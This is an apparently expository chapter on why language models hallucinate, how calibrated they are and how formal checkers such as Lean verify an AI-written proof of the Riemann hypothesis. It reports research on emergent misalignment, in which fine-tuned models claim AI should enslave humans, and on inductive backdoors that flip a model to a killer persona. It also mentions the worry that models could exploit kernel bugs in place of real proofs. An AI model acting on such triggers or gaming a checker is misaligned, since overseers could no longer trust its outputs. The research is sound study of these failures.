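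Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, so the scores are not typical of all easy questions. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and all four were right on only 63%. But people and models found different things difficult. In the larger set of candidate questions, people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and were much better at counting objects.

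### When fine-tuning teaches more than its examples

In the reversal curse, a model learns too little from an example. Fine-tuning can also change a model far more than its examples seem to require. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. Nothing in the data concerned ethics or the model's attitude to people.

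The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans or giving advice that could seriously harm the user. On a broader set chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the selected questions. A version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

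Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code itself therefore can't be the whole cause. The flawed answers are also evidence about the assistant that wrote them, which is deceiving the user if the flaws weren't requested but doing what the user wants if they were. A model that infers hidden causes from text could learn either to write flawed code or to act like someone who would secretly do so. Both fit the training examples, just as the identity rule and the cubic both fitted the numbers 4, 8 and 11.

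Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for the second explanation inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and found that a feature associated with morally questionable characters had become more active. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

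This does not explain why training tends to produce the broader change. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained models on bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The broad solution achieved a lower loss than this narrow one with a parameter change of the same size, and it was less sensitive to small disturbances. A similar tendency towards efficient solutions led networks to the correct rule in the grokking experiments, but it led to a harmful one here.

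The same thing can happen with harmless examples. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the names of 208 bird species from a book published in 1838. Afterwards, about 60% of its answers to questions unrelated to birds were typical of the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as an important recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

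A third experiment used the *Terminator* films, in which the same kind of robot is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. The researchers trained a model only on the protector's goals. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the killer's goals. Nobody could have found this behaviour by reading the fine-tuning examples, because it depended on what the model had learned about the films in pretraining.

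Bayes' rule helps to explain why adding more examples of the same kind would not prevent such results. After fine-tuning on the bird names,

odds of "write as in the 1800s" against "use old names for birds only" = prior odds × (probability of the examples under the first rule / probability under the second).

Both rules predict the old bird names almost perfectly, so the ratio in brackets is close to 1, whether there are 208 examples or 208,000. The result then depends on the prior odds, which favour the broader rule because pretraining text includes many nineteenth-century writers but hardly any modern ones who use outdated names only for birds. The training data would favour the narrower rule only if it included examples for which the two rules make different predictions, such as modern answers to questions about inventions.

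## Whether language models must state falsehoods

A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess the date or decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

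A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Several theorems show that models must sometimes hallucinate, but each applies only to models that meet a certain condition, such as matching the statistics of their training text, answering every question or being able to produce every valid statement. Whether hallucinations are inevitable in practice therefore depends on whether a useful model must meet any of these conditions.

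### Why a good predictor makes errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) describes a conflict between predicting text and telling the truth. People often write sentences such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday", so a good predictor must give sentences of this kind some probability. But such a sentence will almost certainly be false if a model makes it up.

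In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extend the earlier result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare generating statements with a classification task called Is-It-Valid, in which valid statements must be told apart from errors. Every plausible statement is one or the other, and the training text contains only valid ones. Half of the test statements come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely.

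A language model can do this without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. We accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. The main theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_IIV is its misclassification rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ is the difference between how often the model generates statements it would classify as valid and how often the training distribution produces those same statements.

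Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It correctly rejects the wrong dates, which make up half of the test, and wrongly rejects the true date, which makes up the other half, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. δ is 0 because the model accepts nothing. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model's error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

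The proof considers statements above and below the threshold separately:

1. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much.
2. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the classifier rejects. Twice their share of the test equals the share of the training distribution below the threshold. The model generates statements below the threshold equally often, to within δ. Valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

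Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, and so to make the model calibrated in this limited sense. If the accepted statements had too little probability in total, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the cross-entropy loss, and a flexible enough network would learn to do this.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text usually gives an answer, this model's δ is close to 1, and the bound no longer requires any errors. Post-training can move a model partway in this direction. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. However, a large δ doesn't make a model truthful, since a model that answers every question with "1 January" also has a large δ.

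### Facts that occur only once

To apply the bound, we need to know how often the classifier must fail. For facts that follow no pattern, this depends on how many of them the training text leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next example will be new as the share of examples so far that occurred exactly once. This works because an example removed at random from a collection is missing from the rest only if it occurred once.

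In the earlier illustration of rare cases, about 368 of 10,000 examples were the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is 3.7%. The true figure is also 3.7%, because about 368 other kinds are missing from the examples and each makes up one in 10,000 cases. With a million examples, there is a 99% probability that the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the true figure.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows why a classifier can do no better than chance on the missing facts. The training data contain no information about these answers, so we can treat them as drawn at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 dates for an unseen person. On average, it wrongly accepts 100/365 of the wrong dates, and it wrongly rejects the true date with probability 265/365. True dates and wrong dates each make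 up half of the test, so the expected misclassification rate is 1/2. Accepting any other number of dates gives the same result.

Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least about as large as the share of new questions whose answers are missing. The singleton rate, sr, estimates this share. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

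err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 counts the valid replies, which are the true date and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in the sample. The table applies the theorem to birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero. The last column is an upper limit for a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the rest at random.

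| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Error rate of any such model is at least | Error rate of the memorising model is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 0 (no guarantee) | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays in this case. The lower limit approaches 20% only for very large datasets, and even then the correction for the number of wrong dates still applies. The rates also depend on people asking about each person as often as the training text mentions them. If users asked more often about obscure people, the error rate would be higher.

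Country capitals occur many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem doesn't require any errors. Models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to recur, yet models have often invented references. These errors must have another cause, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

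Some errors occur because the model can't represent the pattern. A 3-gram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so it gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and Vempala add that there is no statistical reason for models to make mistakes in arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer.

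The singleton theorem also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely until the right one appears in the training data. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of birthplaces, since a person's name often suggests a country.

### Changing how often facts repeat

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original theorem by controlling how often each fact occurred in the training data. They began with 2-gram models trained on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. One might expect twice that increase from the share of facts seen once alone, but miscalibration also rose, which lowers the theorem's bound on the hallucination rate.

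They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, data with fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations. To test the role of calibration, they left the singleton rate unchanged and repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times late in training. The smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, though it would have continued to improve slightly without the repetition.

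The repetition made the model more confident about some facts, so it generated them more often and made up fewer new ones. The effect depended on when the repetition occurred, which the theorem does not predict. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, whereas early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. A drawback of repetition is that it makes a model more likely to bring up the repeated facts unprompted. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text to reduce verbatim copying, but this experiment suggests that removing them may also increase hallucination.

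### Wrong on infinitely many questions

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, draw a more sweeping conclusion from computability theory. They consider any list of models that a program could generate, which can include every existing language model at every stage of training. They number the models and all possible prompts, then define the correct answer to prompt 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to prompt 2 as something other than the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 1 is then wrong about every prompt, model 2 about every prompt from the second onwards, and every model on the list about infinitely many. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same kind of argument to call hallucination inevitable.

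This proof defines the truth as whatever contradicts the models, and there is no reason to think that facts such as birthdays or capital cities are determined this way. Xu and colleagues also count any incorrect output as a hallucination, including a failed calculation. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem does not cover models that get additional information from a database or a search engine.

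In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but point out that infinitely many prompts can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask prompt 1 half the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, prompt 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every prompt after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many, but users will see an error less than once in a million prompts.

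Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises the answers to all prompts up to a certain length. An alphabet of 27 characters allows about 4 × 10²⁸ prompts of 20 characters, so the program could need an impossible amount of data. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case.

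This is the no-free-lunch problem again, so we can't use either theorem to estimate how often a model will be wrong about real questions, many of which do follow patterns.

### Avoiding errors without saying too little

A program that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) note in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, but it is useless. A good model also needs breadth, the ability to produce a wide range of valid statements. The question of whether a model can have breadth without hallucinating grew out of a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit*.

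In this game, a language is a set of valid strings. An opponent chooses a language from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time. The generator wins if, from some point on, it produces only new strings that belong to the language.

Suppose the strings are whole numbers. The language contains either all of them, positive and negative, or only those from some lower limit upwards, such as −5 or −1,000. The generator can win easily by always naming a number larger than any given so far. But it can never determine which language the numbers come from. If the lowest number so far is −40, the lower limit may be −40, or there may be none.

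Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can win for every list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises their algorithm, which keeps a chain of candidates that fit all the strings so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from the narrowest it has reached. Eventually the true language is in the chain, and any narrower candidate contains only valid strings. The output is then always valid, but it may cover only a tiny part of the language.

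Kalavasis and colleagues require that the generator can produce every unseen string of the language as well. They prove that for most lists of candidates, a large class of models, including next-token predictors, cannot do this without making errors. The number game shows why, since a generator that can name any negative number will make errors if there is a limit, and one that can name only some of them will leave out valid numbers if there isn't.

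Both become possible if the opponent also reveals invalid strings and marks them as invalid. The generator can then assume that there is no limit until a marked number shows otherwise. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training can provide this information, since it identifies wrong outputs.

Later papers require less than complete breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a positive share of the language. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that one half is the largest share that can be guaranteed for every list. This share is an average, so it can hide long gaps. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore uses two measures of density.

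*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the generator to keep making errors at a fixed rate. For every combination of error rate and breadth, there is a list of candidates for which a generator can achieve that combination but no stricter one. Researchers do not yet know when a higher error rate lets a generator cover more of the language. Most of this research leaves out how much computation the generator needs, so it shows which combinations are possible in principle, not what a trained network will achieve.

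### Why tests reward guessing

A model with some breadth can still abstain, or decline to answer, when it would probably be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that models abstain too rarely because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential tests they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, an unhelpful "I don't know" may score lower than an answer that contains a hallucination.

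They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

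A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, then answering with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in each question so that the model can answer or abstain according to the penalty.

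They tested this on SimpleQA with a method for reducing hallucination. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table shows the average score with and without this method.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
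| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every score when the rule was stated. The small gains in the third column call for some caution, because in that condition the models picked the better answer when their answers disagreed, instead of abstaining.

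Stating the rule was not enough to make the models cautious. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that open rubrics would favour methods that reduce hallucination, but it did not train any models, so it does not show how much models would improve if developers adopted those rubrics. In ordinary use, people rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model has to estimate this.

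### How often models guess

One way to measure guessing is the ratio

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions),

which leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly. By this measure, the SimpleQA results above give 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini.

This rate covers only the questions whose answers a model has not learned, so it differs from the share of all the model's answers that are false. If one model has learned the answers to 90 of 100 questions and answers 50% of the rest wrongly, it makes 5 false statements. A model that has learned only 40 of the answers and answers 10% of the rest wrongly makes 6.

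Models differed even more when *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented species of microbes and allowed them to reply "NA". The share of invented species that a model classified anyway ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. Invented names are an easy case because "NA" is always the right reply, so a model can succeed just by declining unfamiliar names, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does by default. With real questions, a model that declines too often misses questions it could have answered correctly, so it also needs a good estimate of how likely each answer is to be right.

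## How reliable a model's probabilities are, and what checking adds

A model that overestimates how likely its answers are to be right states falsehoods with confidence, while one that underestimates this abstains when it could have answered correctly.

### Measuring calibration

When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of, say, 80%, about 80% of them should be correct. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, so researchers group many answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

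| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

This model is overconfident in every group. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which weights each difference by the group's share of the answers:

0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 percentage points, or 0.09.

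A low calibration error does not by itself make the probabilities useful. The model answered 745 of the 1,000 questions correctly, so it would have an error of zero if it gave every answer a probability of 74.5%. Those probabilities would not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration also depends on the questions, so the same model may be calibrated on school mathematics and overconfident about obscure people.

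### Why pretraining tends to calibrate a model

Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. If each question has two possible answers, its average cross-entropy loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, its minimum. Training that minimises this loss therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies.

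Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that the network can easily learn. This assumption is plausible but only partly proved.

Their theory covers the meaning of whole answers as well as single tokens. An answer's probability is split among its possible wordings, so the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. To be calibrated in this sense, a network has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, which it can do only if it can predict from the question alone which answers it is likely to give.

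In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Larger models gave more correct answers but were not noticeably better calibrated. Pretrained models became underconfident when they reasoned in steps about mathematics. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more common than the others. This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it.

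### What post-training changes

Researchers noticed early on that post-training can undo this calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) trace the finding to earlier work, including a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. They measured the effect in six open models using MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The table compares each pretrained model with its post-trained version in the usual chat format.

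| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The calibration error rose by 16 percentage points on average, of which 13 came from post-training itself and about 3 from the chat format.

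One cause is that rewards for correct answers do not favour honest probabilities. Suppose one answer to a question is right with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. A model that gives the first answer with probability q has an expected reward of

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q is 1. Cross-entropy training would have led to a split of 60 to 40, but this reward favours a model that always gives the first answer, although it is wrong 40% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version with supervised fine-tuning, which still minimises cross-entropy, stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version that also went through preference tuning did not.

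Users can also ask a model how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. They asked whether a proposed answer was true and measured the probability of "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". With all three methods, the post-trained models were worse calibrated than the pretrained ones. They were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the method. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the calibration error by 10 to 26 points. This change requires no further training, but it corrects only part of the overconfidence.

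### Training with scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

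Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract this penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the model's stated confidence q equals the chance p that its answer is right, the expected total is p − p(1 − p) = p². A likelier answer therefore always earns more, and an answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of zero, earns nothing. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but with it a likelier answer can earn less. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the zero for an answer that is certainly wrong.

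They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy was 63.0% and its calibration error was 0.37. With the new reward, its accuracy was 62.1% and its calibration error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with the new reward. The model trained with the new reward had therefore learned something general about its own reliability, but it was much less well calibrated on these other questions than on the kind it was trained on.

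In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a similar limit when they trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics. With Damani and colleagues' reward, the calibration error was 0.16 on mathematics and 0.22 on other subjects. Lee and Lee's own method, which also makes the model state its confidence in its reasoning, lowered the error on other subjects to 0.17. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score directly to the tokens that express a model's confidence. The choice of reward matters because some schemes let a model raise its confidence score by giving worse answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues also tried such schemes but did not show that models exploited them on practical datasets.

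### Measuring the spread of meanings

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations, estimates uncertainty without asking the model for it. As Li and Du (2026) describe it in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, the method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether each answer implies the other, and if both do, they belong together.
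3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

Ten phrasings of "Paris" form one group and have an entropy of zero. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday form three groups and have an entropy of log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits), the maximum for three answers. This correctly suggests that the model was guessing.

A strict rule that groups answers only if each implies the other can separate answers that may reflect the same belief. For example, it separates "on 3 July" from "in July", because the first implies the second but not the reverse. Li and Du add that the usual procedure can group the same answers differently depending on their order. They instead let an answer belong partly to several groups.

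More seriously, the method can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned that people use only ten percent of their brains, it may give that answer in every sample, and the entropy is then zero. The entropy measures how much the model's answers differ from one another, but the calculation doesn't check them against the facts. Kalai and colleagues' experiment, in which models abstained when two answers differed, has the same weakness.

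### Repeatable and wrong

Variation in a model's output is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the truth. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and gives 3 July a probability of 40% and two other dates 30% each. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), it will answer "3 July" every time. If its probabilities are calibrated, such answers will still be wrong 60% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation but adds no information about the birthday. A model can also word its answer differently each time and be right every time.

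A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. The order of additions inside a model can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the computer processes together. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Engineers can make the output repeatable by fixing the order of the calculations, but this does not make it more likely to be true.

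### Forecasts of undecided events

Questions about the future are a good test of a model's probabilities, because the answers can't be in its training data. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters estimate the probability of events, such as a company filing to go public by a certain date. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 1.25 points per question on 99 shared questions. The 95% confidence interval ran from a deficit of 4.87 points for the bots to a lead of 2.37.

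In the next tournament, the bots trailed by 0.26 points, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 9 to 20 points in the four tournaments of 2024 and 2025 that Wilson lists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different set of questions, comparing AI systems with people who have an exceptional forecasting record.

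A near-tie does not prove that the teams are equal, and individual bots are still behind the best people. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in spring. The results describe complete systems, not a language model's raw probabilities. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities. Capping is sensible under a logarithmic score, which deducts 6.9 points for a wrong forecast of 99.9% but only 3.5 for a wrong forecast of 97%. These corrections rely on past results, so they may fail when the questions change.

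### How errors compound, and how a checker reverses this

Small probabilities of error add up over long tasks. If each of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all of them succeed with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Real errors are often not independent. In the extreme case, one task in a hundred fails at every step and the others never fail, so 99% of tasks succeed even though each step is still 99% reliable on average. A model may also correct a mistake, but only if something reveals it.

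If a checker can recognise errors, the model can try again. Suppose the model gets each of the 100 steps right 99% of the time, the checker is perfect, and each step allows three independent attempts. All three attempts at a step then fail only once in a million times, and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.9999. Even a method that succeeds once in 1,000 independent tries can be enough, because it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 tries.

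This works only if the checker rarely accepts wrong answers, and it has to be more reliable when correct answers are rarer. On average, the 5,000 tries contain 5 correct answers and 4,995 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones would accept about 50 wrong answers along with the 5 correct ones, so only about 9% of the answers it accepts would be right. If it accepted only one wrong answer in a million, more than 99.8% of them would be right.

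### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Formal proof comes closest to having such a checker. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is both a language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance that all of them were right would be about 4 in 100 million. Lean's checker tests every step, so no such estimate is needed. Even if the model found the proof by inductive guesswork, the finished argument is deductive, so its validity doesn't depend on how often the model failed along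 the way or how confident it was.

A week earlier, another project had used Lean to confirm the hypothesis for all zeros up to a height of 100 million, roughly 250 million of them. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quotes the project's figure of over 240,000 hours of processor time for the check. That result was also certain, but no finite number of checked cases could rule out an exception among the higher zeros. Alpöge's proof does, because it covers every zero.

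The Lean community certified the proof the day after its release. It used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims:

- The formal statement must express the intended theorem.
- The code must compile.
- The code must prove that statement and not some other one.
- The proof must be valid.

People have to judge whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because a, b and c can all be 0. The error is easy to miss, and Lean would accept the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A different mistake could make the formal version of a hard theorem trivially true, and Lean would then accept a worthless proof. Code can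 also prove less than a reader expects. Of the 290 manuscripts that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case because experts had already examined its statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. An AI system has also proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the relevant definitions alone run to about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

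The checker can also have faults. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to approve every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and similar programs. This raised the worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen one try this without being asked.

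One remedy is to run several separately written checkers on the same proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled and that its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof. Breitner had also built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That guarantee still depends on set theory being sound and the computer running the program correctly, but assuming both is much safer than trusting the model.

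Certification also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. The Lean community still expects mathematicians to work out and explain the new ideas in the proof.

### Questions without such a checker

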